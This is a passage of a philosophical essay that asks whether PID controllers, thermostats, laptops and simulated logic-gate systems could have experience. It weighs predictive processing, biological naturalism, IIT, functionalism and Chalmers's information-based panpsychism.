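In the earlier example of a warming room, the controller had an integral gain of 1, a proportional gain of 10 and a derivative gain of 5. In the third minute the room is at 19 °C, 1 degree below the set-point, and rising steadily by 1 degree a minute, so the output changes by 1 − 10 − 0 = −9 percentage points. The heater was at 20% in the second minute, so it drops to 11%, as before.

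The derivation needs some assumptions that are false of real rooms. For example, in the controller's model, an action affects the temperature, its rate of change and the change in that rate equally. But Baltieri and Buckley point out that a controller doesn't need an accurate model to regulate well. They simulated a car's cruise control without the derivative term. When an unexpected force such as wind pushed on the car, the controller soon brought it back to its target speed of 10 km/h.

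The simulated controller could also tune itself. In predictive processing, changing the precision of a signal changes how strongly the brain responds to it, which Millidge and colleagues mention as a possible explanation of attention. Baltieri and Buckley let the controller estimate its own precisions, and therefore its own gains, from the size of its errors. For example, typical errors of half a unit have a variance of about 0.25, which leads to a gain of about 4. In tests on 20 simulated cars, the self-tuned controllers recovered from a disturbance with less total error but were more sensitive to sensor noise.

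So if minimising precision-weighted prediction error were enough for experience, PID controllers would have experience. One could object that the oven doesn't predict anything, and that the derivation only shows that the oven's arithmetic has the same form as a kind of prediction. An ordinary PID program doesn't store probabilities, and an engineer who chooses a gain of 10 needn't think of it as a precision.

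A better reason to exclude the oven is that it never revises its estimate of the temperature. In the derivation, the estimate always equals the set-point, so there is action but hardly any perception. If experience were a system's best estimate of the world, as some predictive theories suggest, the oven would always experience its set temperature, even when the oven was cold.

But engineers can easily build a controller that does revise its estimates. Many navigation systems use a Kalman filter, which combines a prediction with a new reading, weighting each by its reliability. Millidge and colleagues note that the Kalman filter too is a special case of predictive coding, so a controller that uses one would meet the stricter condition.

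Accurate estimates don't always improve control, either. Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference*, simulated a block that had to reach a target on a frictionless surface and stay there. A standard design estimated the block's position accurately and used the estimate to choose a force. When an outside force missing from its model pushed the block, its estimates became wrong and the block drifted away.

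The active inference controller had a false model, in which an imaginary spring pulled the block towards the target and an imaginary damper slowed it down. The controller acted to make the block move as if the spring and damper were real. Baltieri and Buckley show that the way it coped with unexpected forces is equivalent to integral control. A PID controller's success at reducing errors is therefore poor evidence that it perceives its surroundings.

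### Comparing possible futures

Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who developed active inference, agrees that minimising prediction error isn't enough. In his view, consciousness requires a model with temporal depth, meaning one that covers the future and lets the system compare the consequences of its possible actions.

*A tale of two densities* describes an organism's model as a control system for choosing courses of action that keep the organism within its normal limits. A PID controller running a heater does not choose in this way, because it does not predict what would happen if it applied more heat or less.

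Some controllers choose their actions by predicting the results. Chemical plants and some large buildings use model predictive control, in which a program simulates several plans, picks the cheapest one that meets its targets, carries out the first step and then plans again. Suppose a room is at 18 °C at five o'clock and has to be at least 19 °C at seven. An hour of heating raises the temperature by 2 degrees, and an hour without heating lowers it by 1. An hour's heating costs £1 before six o'clock and £3 afterwards. The program would heat the room to 20 °C by six and let it cool to 19 °C by seven, because this costs £1 and heating only after six would cost £3.

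| Plan | Temperature at seven | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No heating | 16 °C | £0 |
| Heat in the first hour | 19 °C | £1 |
| Heat in the second hour | 19 °C | £3 |
| Heat in both hours | 22 °C | £4 |

The controller compares the consequences of its possible actions and selects heating the room in the first hour, so it meets the simplest form of Friston's requirement. If planning two hours ahead isn't deep enough, an engineer can extend the plan to two weeks, but it is hard to see why that would produce an experience. Friston could also require the system to represent itself as the one acting. That would exclude this program, but his account would then depend partly on self-representation, and engineers can build simple versions of that too.

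It is also unclear whether every experience involves this kind of comparison. A person half asleep in a hot bath feels the warmth without seeming to weigh any courses of action. Friston can reply that the person's brain still has a model capable of making the comparison, or that the brain is making it unconsciously. The requirement then concerns what kind of system has experiences, and doesn't explain why that particular feeling is conscious.

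### Competing needs

The neuropsychologist Mark Solms starts from feelings. An animal usually can't satisfy all its needs at once, and according to Solms it can't just add them up, because they are different in kind. Being very hungry and slightly thirsty calls for different behaviour from being very thirsty and slightly hungry. The animal has to put one need first, and in a situation that its reflexes can't handle, it has to find out as it goes along whether it is meeting that need. Solms identifies feeling with the animal's changing uncertainty about how well it is doing this.

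People usually breathe without noticing it, for example, but someone trapped in a smoky room feels an urgent need for air that takes priority over everything else. The feeling gets stronger or weaker as the person tries different ways out.

The oven's controller has only one need, if a set-point counts as a need, so it never has to prioritize. The planning controller balances warmth against cost, but treats both as parts of a single problem. An engineer could come closer to Solms's condition with a greenhouse controller that keeps frost, drought and disease separate, determines which is most urgent, and tracks how uncertain it is about dealing with each. Solms's theory implies that a machine of the right kind would have feelings. But someone who doubts that the controller feels anything will accept that it registers uncertainty and deny that it feels it, because they doubt the theory's claim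 that registering the uncertainty and feeling it are the same thing.

Moffat (2026), in *Perspectival Control Identity Theory*, suggests that consciousness in systems with many needs is a shared internal signal that makes those needs comparable. In this proposal, a component called a viability integrator produces the signal by combining what is happening now, what the system expects to happen, the state of each need, and the signal's previous value.

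The mathematics starts with a score for how well the system is doing overall. The urgency of a need is the rate at which the score rises as that need is met. Suppose each shortage lowers the score by the square of its size, and an animal is 3 units short of water and 1 unit short of food. The urgencies are then 6 and 2, so a small drink raises the score about three times as much as an equally small meal. After the animal drinks 2 units of water, both urgencies are 2.

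The same signal must guide action, attention and learning, or the animal might look for water while learning only about food. Moffat also requires that no other pathway bypass the signal by carrying the same information. A component counts as part of the conscious subject only if the signal's effect on it changes how well the system does and the component's output affects the signal, so a display that only shows the signal to an engineer doesn't count.

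The PID controller doesn't meet the theory's conditions because it has only one need and so has nothing to coordinate. A planning controller also fails to meet them if its plans affect only the heater. But Moffat describes a simulated creature that could meet them. It moves around a grid looking for food and water, avoids fire and cold, and learns which sights predict trouble. Its needs are numbers that a designer chose, which the theory allows.

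On this theory, the degree of consciousness depends on how much the shared signal matters to the system's success. A simple creature on a grid might depend on the signal for everything it does, whereas a person relies on habits and reflexes much of the time. The creature could therefore count as more conscious than the person, which would be a strange result. Moffat doesn't commit to one way of measuring the degree, so he could choose one that avoids this result, but he would need a reason that didn't assume the creature was barely conscious.

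Moffat proposes many tests. For example, if engineers scramble parts of the signal that no component uses, the content of experience should stay the same, and if the components split into two separate groups, experience should lose its unity. Researchers can check such predictions in people against reports and judgements of similarity, but in the simulated creature they can check only whether its behaviour and internal signals change as predicted. Moffat accepts that success would show that such a system can be built and behaves in line with the theory, but he doesn't treat it as proof that the machine has qualia.

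### Having something at stake

Perhaps the oven and the simulated creature lack a stake in what they do. An animal dies if it fails to regulate its own temperature, but a thermostat keeps working whether the room is warm or cold.

This is a real difference, but some very simple controllers also regulate the conditions they need to keep working. For example, a laptop's fan controller runs the fan faster when the processor gets hot. If the processor runs the control program, the program is protecting the chip it runs on. Few people would say that the fan controller has feelings but the thermostat doesn't.

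The usual reply is that a living thing, besides protecting itself, continuously makes the parts it is made of. Biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this autopoiesis, or self-production. A cell builds the molecules that build the rest of the cell. The laptop was built in a factory, and when its fan wears out, someone has to replace it.

Seth defends what he calls biological naturalism, the view that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. On this view, the oven has no experience because it isn't alive, however well it predicts or controls anything.

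One objection is that this revives vitalism, the discredited idea that living things contain a special force. Seth answers that consciousness might depend on ordinary physical properties that living things have and computers lack, which requires no "neo-vitalistic magic". He points out that some biological functions, such as digestion and metabolism, necessarily involve particular material properties.

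Block objects that tying consciousness to life is chauvinistic, because it might wrongly exclude a thinking, suffering being made of silicon. Seth replies that life needn't be based on carbon. He also thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. These two points make the view less chauvinistic but also less definite, because it is unclear which features of life a machine would need.

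A harder objection is that life may not be what matters, even though every system we are confident is conscious is alive. All of those systems also contain water and have an evolutionary history. Seth says that he aims to give reasons to doubt that computation is enough for consciousness, not to show that a conscious artefact is impossible. Those reasons could be good even if life turned out not to be necessary, but they wouldn't then be enough to rule out that the oven is conscious.

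Seth suggests that brains might depend on continuous quantities and precise timing, which standard computation doesn't fully capture. An analogue PID controller that stores its running sum as charge on a capacitor has both. If it isn't conscious, it must lack something else, which on Seth's view is life.

### Bacteria and machines that repair themselves

Bacteria are a useful test because some of them use the same kind of control as the oven. Baltieri and Buckley cite research that found integral feedback in the system bacteria use to swim towards helpful chemicals. Unlike the oven, a bacterium also makes its own parts and dies if it can't get food.

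Biological naturalism allows bacteria to be conscious but doesn't imply that they are, since Seth says that not all living systems need be conscious. On this view, life is at most one of the conditions for consciousness. If dogs are conscious and bacteria aren't, the theory needs something besides life to explain the difference, such as the kind of planning or coordination described above.

*From Maps to Metabolism*, a 2026 preprint, links consciousness and life more closely. It describes consciousness as an intrinsic property of living organisation, not something that appears only once life becomes complex. Taken literally, this implies that bacteria have some form of consciousness. The preprint criticises functionalism for implying that rocks and clouds are conscious. Its own position is much more restrictive, but most people would still find the implication about bacteria surprising.

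The preprint *From Maps to Metabolism* says that having living parts isn't enough. Researchers connected a culture of living rat neurons to a mobile robot, so that the neurons received signals from its sensors and sent commands to its wheels. According to the preprint, the system showed no sign of agency or understanding, because the neurons had lost the bodily context that gives their activity significance. But the lack of such signs is weak evidence that the neurons had no experience, because a few simple movements of a robot wouldn't reveal a faint experience.

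The preprint requires closure, meaning that the system as a whole produces and maintains every part that keeps it going. It cites mathematical work by Robert Rosen and Aloisius Louie to argue that closure is all or nothing, so adding parts to a machine can't make it slightly closed.

A heating controller could run on its own solar panel. A second could also replace its worn-out parts, and a third could have a small workshop that makes all of its parts, including those of the workshop. On an all-or-nothing view, a machine that makes everything except one screw has no more claim to consciousness than an ordinary oven, but it might qualify once it makes the screw too. The mathematics could be right about closure without showing that experience begins at the same point, because it does not describe experience.

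People with artificial hearts pose a similar difficulty, because they are conscious even though their bodies depend on a part they didn't make and can't repair. A defender could say that closure belongs to the body's chemistry, which continues around the artificial heart. But if closure within individual cells is enough, the rat neurons had it too.

Seth's view is easier to apply to the heating controller because it doesn't depend on this sharp line. On his view, the more a machine resembles a living thing, the more plausible it is that the machine is conscious. It would still be strange if the controller's consciousness depended on the workshop, since the controller might regulate the room in exactly the same way without it.

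### A history that nothing else can take over

*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, another 2026 preprint, replaces life with a requirement about a system's history. It sets four conditions for minimal experience:

1. The system continues through an unbroken chain of physical causes.
2. It settles between alternatives by its own internal processes.
3. What it settles on changes the conditions under which it settles later questions.
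4. The consequences stay in that same physical history, so a copy can't take them over.

The preprint excludes a conventional thermostat because someone could replace it with an equivalent one without interrupting any history built up inside it. This is true of a thermostat with a single switching temperature, but not of a PID controller. If the controller's running sum is 25 and its replacement starts at zero, the heating drops and the room gets cold until the sum builds up again.

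The PID controller arguably meets the other conditions too. Its circuit persists, and the controller determines how much heat to supply. Some PID controllers calculate each output by adding a change to the last one, so every decision is also the starting point for the next. The third condition doesn't require learning or permanent change, since the preprint counts short-lived adaptation. A defender of the preprint could argue that following a fixed rule isn't really settling between alternatives. But bacteria also follow chemical rules, and under the preprint's account, those that meet its conditions can have minimal experience.

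So the reason for excluding the thermostat doesn't exclude the PID controller. This may be an unavoidable consequence of the preprint's view, which doesn't rule out experience in engineered controllers. The view also allows one body to contain several minimal subjects, if separate systems within it each meet the conditions.

The preprint presents the link to experience as a conjecture. Its experiments used language models, which are programs that generate text one piece at a time. In 12 trials, a program saved a model's state partway through its work, ended the process and continued from the saved state in a new one. The results were exactly the same as without the interruption. This shows that breaking a system's physical history doesn't have to change what it computes, but the experiments don't test whether the break affects experience.

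An engineer could also copy the running sum from an oven's controller into a new one and throw the old one away. The oven would bake exactly as before. But on this theory, if the old controller was a subject of experience, that subject would be gone, and the new controller would at most be a different one.

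## Ordinary computers: program and hardware

The PID controller in an oven needs about 38 bits of memory and does one job. A laptop has billions of times as much memory and switches between hundreds of jobs. Its operating system, the program that runs the other programs, already has several of the features theorists have proposed adding to the controller.

The operating system keeps a record of every running program, including how much memory it is using and how much processor time it has had. In one common design, the scheduler, which shares out processor time, uses this record to pick the program that has had the least time. Suppose a browser has had 12 milliseconds, a music player 7 and a backup program 9. The music player runs next, until its total passes 9. If the user gives a program higher priority, the scheduler counts its time more slowly.

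The gap between a program's fair share of processor time and the time it has received is an accumulated error. This kind of scheduler therefore resembles the integral part of a PID controller, except that it regulates the laptop's own activity.

The operating system also handles faults. When a program tries to use memory that belongs to another program, the processor interrupts it, and the operating system usually shuts it down and logs the event and the time. So a laptop keeps records of particular past events, which the oven's controller can't do.

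### Tomasik's case for the laptop

Brian Tomasik (2014), a former software engineer, argues that personal computers "deserve to be called marginally sentient" because they resemble brains in many ways. The operating system allocates processing much as attention does, and a key press interrupts it as a sudden noise interrupts a person. Log files record events, as memory does, and programs pass results to other programs. Some database software predicts how long different ways of running a search will take, then picks one. Tomasik gives most weight to the combination of these features. He considers a 1995 operating system closer to a brain than a 2015 image-recognition network, although the network is more advanced.

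Tomasik's most detailed comparison is with Task Manager, a Windows program that shows how much of the processor each running program is using. Graziano's attention schema is a simplified model of attention that helps to control it. Task Manager similarly leaves out the mechanism and shows a simple percentage, and the user can then change a program's priority or stop it. Tomasik calls this a very crude attention schema, but he doesn't think that opening Task Manager makes a laptop conscious.

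Task Manager is a weak example because a person reads the display and makes the decision. Closing its window has almost no effect on how the laptop divides processor time. Tomasik replies that engineers could let Task Manager act without a person, and that other systems already allocate resources automatically by measuring their own performance. The scheduler is a better example because it uses its own records. Log files have the same weakness as Task Manager, since a laptop writes most of its log entries for a technician to read. Someone who remembers burning a hand, by contrast, uses the memory to avoid the stove.

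Tomasik also discusses people who disagree with him, such as the writer Raymond Tallis, who held that the latest supercomputer is no more conscious than a pocket calculator, since both only pass unconscious impulses through unconscious circuits. Tomasik suspects that people hold this view partly because they know how computers work. He imagines an explorer in 1750 who finds a running laptop in the Amazon rainforest and is astonished that it can do arithmetic. But a radio would astonish him too, so astonishment isn't a good guide to consciousness either.

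Dennett compared consciousness to a step-by-step computer that the brain simulates, so he had to explain why real step-by-step computers aren't conscious. He answered that brains reflect on themselves more than computers do. Tomasik replies that self-reflection comes in degrees, so a laptop could still have a little of what matters for consciousness.

Tomasik accepts two reasons for doubt. People can design a computer to seem sentient even though very little is going on inside it, as with simple chatbots. And people are related to other animals, so if brains have some crucial ingredient that science has missed, animals are more likely than laptops to have it. The second reason seems stronger because it doesn't depend on any theory of consciousness. He also concedes that an ordinary laptop hardly learns from reward, and that it isn't clear what would make one suffer.

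His conclusion fits the broader view he defends in *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness*, that consciousness is intrinsic to computation and that every physical process computes something. On that view, a laptop has some kind of experience regardless of its parallels with a brain. Someone who rejects the view can accept most of the listed parallels and still doubt that these functions produce experience.

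### Theories written as short programs

Muehlhauser's (2017) *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* investigates which kinds of beings merit moral concern, to guide Open Philanthropy's grant-making. One appendix uses short pieces of code and existing programs to show how theories of consciousness could be made clearer. A theorist would write a theory's conditions as a program, then ask whether a machine running it would be conscious.

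Global workspace theory is easy to treat in this way:

```
while True:
    messages = [m.report() for m in modules]
    winner = max(messages, key=strength)
    for m in modules:
        m.receive(winner)
```

Every module submits a message, the strongest message wins, and every module receives it. A computer running these lines would have competition, limited capacity and broadcast, like the car's message network. A defender of the theory who doubts that the computer would have experiences might say that `receive` has to do more than store the message. The defender then has to write a version that does more, which is harder than saying in English that the modules must "use" the message, because a programmer has to specify what using it involves.

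Code also makes it easy to check whether a theory depends on its vocabulary. A programmer can call a function `feel_pain`, but renaming it `f7` doesn't change how the program works. If the function has anything to do with pain, that must be because of what it does.

This method is better at making a theory precise than at showing whether it is true. Leibniz imagined walking through a thinking machine as if it were a mill and finding only parts that push one another. A full printout of the rules a human brain follows would presumably look just as lifeless as the five lines above. Muehlhauser thought that mammals, birds and fish were more likely than not to be conscious and that insects were unlikely to be, but he called his probabilities "made-up" and hard to justify.

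### Source code, process or chip

When someone asks whether a program is conscious, it is unclear what they mean by "program". The source code is text that someone could print in a book, and it does nothing until a computer runs it. Hardly anyone would say that the text has experiences.

A process is a running program together with its current stored values. Functionalists would naturally look for experience in a process, because its states cause one another. But the operating system can stop a process for a few milliseconds, save its values, run something else, and then restart it on another processor. A functionalist can say that an experience would survive these gaps, since the same states still follow in the same order.

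Processes can also run inside other processes. A laptop can run a virtual machine, a program that imitates a second computer with its own operating system. If a program inside the virtual machine were conscious, a functionalist would have to say whether the virtual machine was also conscious or only contained something conscious.

The physical chip stays much the same whether it is running a spreadsheet or a game. Under IIT, any experience would belong to the chip, because experience depends on how physical parts affect one another. Seth would also look at the physical system, and would doubt that the chip is conscious, because it isn't alive.

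*If consciousness is dynamically relevant* (2023) argues that if consciousness affects how a physical system changes over time, an AI system running on computer chips can't be conscious. Manufacturers design and test chips to follow the required computation exactly and to suppress anything that would make them depart from it, so consciousness couldn't affect what the chips do.

A functionalist can answer that consciousness has its effects through the computation. If pain is a computational state, a chip that runs the computation correctly lets the pain have all its usual effects. The opposing argument works only if consciousness would make the chip do something its program didn't specify.

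### Whether a rock can run the oven's program

If experience depends on which program a system is running, there has to be a fact about which program that is. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton, such as Block's Coke machine, has a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In 1990, Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the same structure as the program.

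In the earlier example of a warming room, the oven controller's outputs in three successive minutes were 33%, 20% and 11%. Suppose a rock is slowly warming in the sun, and its temperature in the first minute stands for "33%", in the second for "20%", and in the third for "11%". On this reading, the rock has gone through the same states as the controller. With a long enough list of labels, the rock could match any other program too. If running the right program were enough for experience, the rock would seem to have every experience there is.

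Banning labels doesn't avoid the problem, because even with a microcontroller, somebody has to say which voltage counts as 1. According to *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025), researchers can show that various physical systems can do any computation a computer can, but only with a suitable way of decoding the systems' states.

Chalmers replied that an object runs a program only if it goes through a matching series of states and would also have gone through the right states if the inputs had been different. If the room had been at 19 °C in the second minute instead of 18 °C, the controller's output would have been 4%, but the rock would have been just as warm and its label would still have been "20%".

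This condition isn't enough by itself. Chalmers found that an object with a reliable clock and an adjustable dial could meet it for any finite automaton that takes no inputs. He therefore also required that each of a program's variables correspond to a different part of the object, and that those parts affect one another as the program's rules specify. The oven's controller stores its running sum in one place and its last error in another. The rock's temperature is a single quantity, so it can't correspond to both.

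Chalmers's reply deals with the rock, but it makes experience depend on things that never happen. The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised this problem in 1989. Suppose the oven's controller has a circuit that stops the running sum from growing when the heater reaches its limit, and one evening the heater never reaches it. Cutting a wire in that circuit beforehand would have changed nothing that happened in the rest of the controller that evening. But the controller would no longer have been running the same program, because it would have behaved differently on a colder night. If an experience depended on running that program, cutting an unused wire could have removed the experience.

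IIT has a similar consequence. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, explain that on IIT a silent neuron contributes to experience if it could fire, but not if something has made it unable to fire. So this consequence isn't a reason to prefer IIT to functionalism.

### The same control law in two circuits

An engineer can build a PID controller from analogue amplifiers, without a computer. One amplifier subtracts the sensor's voltage from a voltage that represents the set-point. Three more amplifiers each take this difference. The first multiplies it, the second accumulates it as charge on a capacitor, and the third responds to how fast it is changing. A last amplifier adds their three output voltages to set the heater. A microcontroller, a small computer on one chip, can run a program that follows the same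 control law.

| | Amplifiers | Microcontroller |
|---|---|---|
| Where the running sum is | Charge on a capacitor | Digits in memory |
| How it calculates the three terms | All at once, in separate parts | In turn, in one arithmetic circuit |
| What happens between readings | The voltages keep changing | The stored values stay the same |
| How to change the control law | Rewire the circuit | Load another program |

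Functionalism treats the two controllers alike if the control law is the right level of description. Both have a part that holds the running sum, and both would respond correctly to other temperatures. They differ at a more detailed level, because one calculates the three terms together and the other calculates them in turn. A functionalist could say that this difference matters, but would then need a reason for choosing that level of detail. The more detail the theory requires, the fewer systems can have the same experience as a human, which brings back Block's worry about chauvinism.

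On IIT, the two controllers may differ in whether they are conscious, though not simply because one is analogue. In the amplifier circuit, the error affects the three terms and the terms affect the output, but no signal returns from the output to the error inside the controller. At this level the whole circuit is feedforward, so its Φ is zero. Any experience would belong to the separate amplifiers, because each amplifier's output is usually connected back to its own input. The automatic-reset design feeds the controller's output back into the calculation, so its loop would include more of the circuit. On IIT, therefore, two analogue controllers that follow the same law could differ from each other as well as from the microcontroller.

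### A computer that simulates four logic gates

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, used IIT to compare a system with a very small programmable computer that simulates it. Albantakis and colleagues had earlier compared three coin counters that did the same job with different wiring.

The system has four logic gates, P, Q, R and S, each either on or off. The computer that simulates it has 117 units and uses the same basic design as a laptop, with its program stored in memory. Four of the computer's registers hold the simulated states of P, Q, R and S.

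Four on-off gates have 16 possible combined states, so a list of the state that follows each one describes everything the gates can do. The computer stores this list as its program. At each step, a selector circuit uses the present state to pick out the next one. A buffer holds the new state until the computer's clock triggers its transfer to the registers. The computer needs eight updates for each update of the four gates, but otherwise the two go through the same states in the same order indefinitely.

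| | Four gates | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Is the whole irreducible? | Yes | No (φ = 0) |
| Conscious systems, according to IIT | One, made of all four gates | 24 small ones |
| Φ | High for such a small system | 6 or less for each |

IIT therefore implies that the computer contains up to 24 faint experiences, none of which resembles the experience of the four gates. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) explains that the small systems are parts such as the clock and the memory registers, and that they would be the same whatever the computer was simulating. It calls the computer as a whole an aggregate of "dust". If an oven's microcontroller is similar, its clock might have a faint experience on IIT, but that experience would have nothing to do with heat and would be the same if the chip ran a different program.

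The result also held in a second test that Marshall and colleagues describe, in which the computer simulated four units that follow Rule 110. Under this rule, each unit's next state depends on its own present state and those of its two neighbours. These units affect one another in a very different pattern from the four gates, so IIT implies that they have a different experience. The computer only needed a new program to simulate them, and its own small conscious systems stayed simple and much the same.

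Marshall and colleagues report that the computer still doesn't match the four gates it simulates when it is analyzed at coarser levels than single logic gates. A coarser level may be the right one, since people usually describe a laptop in terms of registers and processors, and IIT allows a group of units to count as one unit and several updates to count as one. But IIT requires each group to be integrated in its own right, and the groups that meet this requirement don't correspond to the simulated gates. Bottlenecks in the computer's design also stop its parts from forming one strongly integrated system.

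A larger computer of the same kind would have the same bottlenecks. Findlay and colleagues conclude that, according to IIT, a digital computer could copy a person's behaviour, possibly even by simulating the neurons in their brain, without copying their experience. Tononi and Koch had already claimed that such a computer would experience "next to nothing". The conclusion covers only computers of the standard design. Marshall and colleagues plan to study neuromorphic chips. These have many parallel connections, more like a brain's, which could give them a much higher Φ.

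The calculation shows what IIT implies about a computer, but it isn't evidence that IIT is true. Someone who finds the result unbelievable could treat it as a reason to reject the theory. Albantakis, who worked on the calculation, expects the dispute to depend on which theory better explains human consciousness, not on how sophisticated computers become.

### Functionalist replies

Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, responded to Tononi and Koch's version of the claim, which he called a particularly strong form of anti-functionalism. He used versions of a well-known thought experiment in which surgeons gradually replace a person's neurons with artificial devices that respond the same way. The person behaves normally throughout and never reports any change.

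Now suppose one standard computer gradually takes over the work of all the devices. On IIT, the person's experience would disappear or break into fragments, although they would still say they were conscious. A supporter of IIT can accept this, since the theory doesn't treat reports as reliable in every kind of system. But they then have to explain how anyone's judgement that they are conscious depends on being conscious, when the same judgement would occur without consciousness. Shanahan saw merit in both approaches and didn't conclude that functionalism is true. He thought people should wait for human-level AI before deciding whether to call it conscious.

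Pelczar argues in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* that a system can have a conscious mind if its input-output architecture is comparable to that of a human brain, whatever internal structure supports it. On this view, a computer with such an architecture would be conscious even if integrated information theory (IIT) implied that it contained only faint, separate experiences. But this condition seems to place very few limits on the system's internal structure, and it isn't clear that it would exclude a giant table of stored responses.

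In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma defend a stricter functionalism that requires more than matching inputs and outputs. Their example is a system with an input u and two internal switches, x and y. At each step, x takes y's previous value, and y turns on if exactly one of x and u was on. Only x is visible from outside. Kanai and Ma compare three machines that give the same outputs.

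| Machine | How it works | What happens if someone tries to hold y on |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | Stores x and y and updates them by the rule | Later states change as in the original |
| Unfolded circuit | Has separate gates for every step | They must hold a different gate on at each step |
| Lookup table | Stores an output for each series of inputs | No part of the table corresponds to y |

Only the register machine has the same internal organisation as the original. Kanai and Ma also require its states to be real distinctions in the machine that affect how it responds when disturbed, not groupings chosen by an observer. This is another way to exclude the rock. They argue that if consciousness depends on this kind of organisation, any machine with the right organisation is conscious, including one running a simulation. They don't claim that any present computer has the right organisation.

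By this standard, the 117-unit computer plausibly has the same organisation as the four gates. Changing one of its four data registers between steps changes the later states just as changing the corresponding gate would. A supporter of IIT will answer that the original gates act on one another directly, while the registers do so only through a shared selector circuit and a stored program. Both sides agree that a system's internal causes matter, but they disagree about whether those causes can run through shared machinery.

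Kanai and Ma also discuss the common objection that a simulated brain is no more conscious than simulated water is wet. A simulated oven can't bake real bread, but if an engineer connects a simulated controller to a real sensor and heater, it controls a real oven as well as any other controller would. The comparison with water therefore doesn't settle the matter, because experience might be like heat, which the simulation doesn't produce, or like control, which it does. Kanai and Ma conclude that anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious has to identify what it lacks. IIT's supporters say it lacks integration and Seth says it lacks life, so a functionalist still has to argue that experience requires neither.

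## Accepting that the controller has some experience

A theorist can also keep a theory unchanged and accept that some very simple systems have experiences, as Tononi did with the grid of logic gates. Christof Koch has also endorsed IIT and its implication that consciousness is widespread, according to Schwitzgebel, who considers him the most influential neuroscientist of consciousness from the 1990s to the early 2010s.

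### Information with two aspects

In his 1994 commentary on Lloyd, Chalmers asked what could exclude a thermostat from having experience, but he had no theory on which it would have any. He proposed a possible theory in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), and in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) he worked out what it might imply for thermostats.

The theory defines information broadly, as any physical difference that affects something else. Two positions of a light switch that both leave the light on count as the same information state. A scratch on the back of a compact disc doesn't change the disc's information, because it doesn't affect the player.

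Experiences also differ in an orderly way. Colour experiences, for example, vary along three dimensions, and similar colours lie close together. Chalmers argues that the visual system must contain a matching set of physical differences, because people can report the differences between colours and act on them. He suggests that information has a physical aspect and an experiential aspect, and that a basic law of nature connects the two.

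The unrestricted version of the theory implies that a thermostat has experiences, because it gives all information an experiential aspect. A more cautious version gives one to only some information. Chalmers's thermostat can heat, cool or do nothing, so it would have three different experiences with no further structure. He compares them to seeing nothing but black, white or grey, though he says even this is too rich and suggests imagining a "flash" of experience without concepts or thought.

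Chalmers gives three main reasons to take seriously the idea that a thermostat has some experience. First, if experience disappears somewhere on the way down from people through mice, fish and slugs to thermostats, it either stops suddenly or becomes much poorer than the animal's perception, and he finds both odd. Second, he thinks it would be arbitrary if a system with n elements had no experience but one with n + 1 did. Third, if experience is a fundamental property, like mass, one would expect to find it in simple systems too.

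The argument about n + 1 elements is weaker than it looks, because a threshold for experience needn't depend on the number of elements. Connecting one wire can turn a feedforward circuit into a loop, which is a definite change in how the circuit works. Someone who thinks experience requires loops has a reason to put the threshold at that change. The last argument depends on Chalmers's view that no physical facts can fully explain experience, so it won't persuade a functionalist.

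He also answers several common objections. People may feel that a thermostat has no room for experience, or that they understand it too well to suppose it has any. He replies that a complete understanding of the brain's processing wouldn't reveal experience either. He accepts that someone could build a thermostat without adding consciousness, but notes that parents don't add it separately to a child.

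Chalmers doesn't claim to have shown that thermostats have experiences. He suspects that the theory should be restricted in some way, though thermostats might still have experiences under the restricted version. He also considers the possibility that they have only some unfamiliar property from which experiences are made.

### Which differences count

The PID controller's 38 bits of memory allow up to about 275 billion possible states, many more than Chalmers's thermostat has. On the unrestricted theory, its experience would change whenever a stored value changed in a way that affected something. But we can decide what counts as the same state in more than one way.

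Take the controller from the earlier example, with a set-point of 20 °C, and compare two histories that end at 19 °C.

| Errors so far | Output now | Output if the next reading is also 19 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 11% | 17% |
| −1, 1, 1 | 11% | 12% |

If only the present effect on the heater matters, the two controllers are in the same state and should have the same experience. If effects on later outputs matter too, they are in different states. The theory needs a rule for choosing between these descriptions, or it implies that each controller has two experiences at once.

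Chalmers acknowledges that slightly different ways of describing the processes in his own head might give him several close "phenomenal relatives", each with almost the same experiences as his. He finds this harder to accept than the idea that a thermostat has experiences. One possible restriction is that experience requires information to be amplified, so that a small difference has large effects. But a thermostat would plausibly meet this requirement, because a tiny electrical signal from its sensor can switch on a powerful heater.

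### Experience in the parts

Panpsychism implies that there is experience somewhere in an oven, but not necessarily that the oven's controller has any. Chalmers describes a version that draws on the philosopher Bertrand Russell. It starts from the idea that physics describes what mass and charge do, but not what they are in themselves. Their inner nature may be experiential, or made of something from which experiences can form. Physical things would then have an inner nature, and experience would have a place in the physical world.

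On this view, every electron in the controller might have a trace of experience, and so might every electron in the baking tray. But a crowd doesn't have a headache just because some of the people in it do, and likewise the controller needn't have an experience of its own just because its electrons do.

The combination problem is the difficulty of explaining how small experiences could make up a larger one. William James illustrated it in 1890 by imagining twelve men standing close together, each given one word of a sentence and thinking hard about it. He argued that nobody would be thinking the whole sentence.

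Panpsychists have to solve this problem for human experience before they can say anything definite about ovens. Chalmers suggests that small experiences might combine according to the information the parts carry together, not their location. The controller might then have its own experience, because its stored values jointly determine the heat. Alternatively, an extra law of nature might produce a large experience when the small parts are suitably organised. That would be less elegant, and researchers would still have to discover which kinds of organisation the law covered.

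Chalmers thinks "panpsychism" is a slightly misleading name for his suggestion. He wouldn't say that a rock has experiences, only that it may contain systems that do. He thinks it makes more sense to speak of a thermostat's own experience, because people identify a thermostat by the information it processes. This explains how we talk about rocks and thermostats, but it seems a poor basis for deciding which of them is a subject, since a thermostat wouldn't stop having experiences because somebody used it as a paperweight.

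### Error signals as feelings

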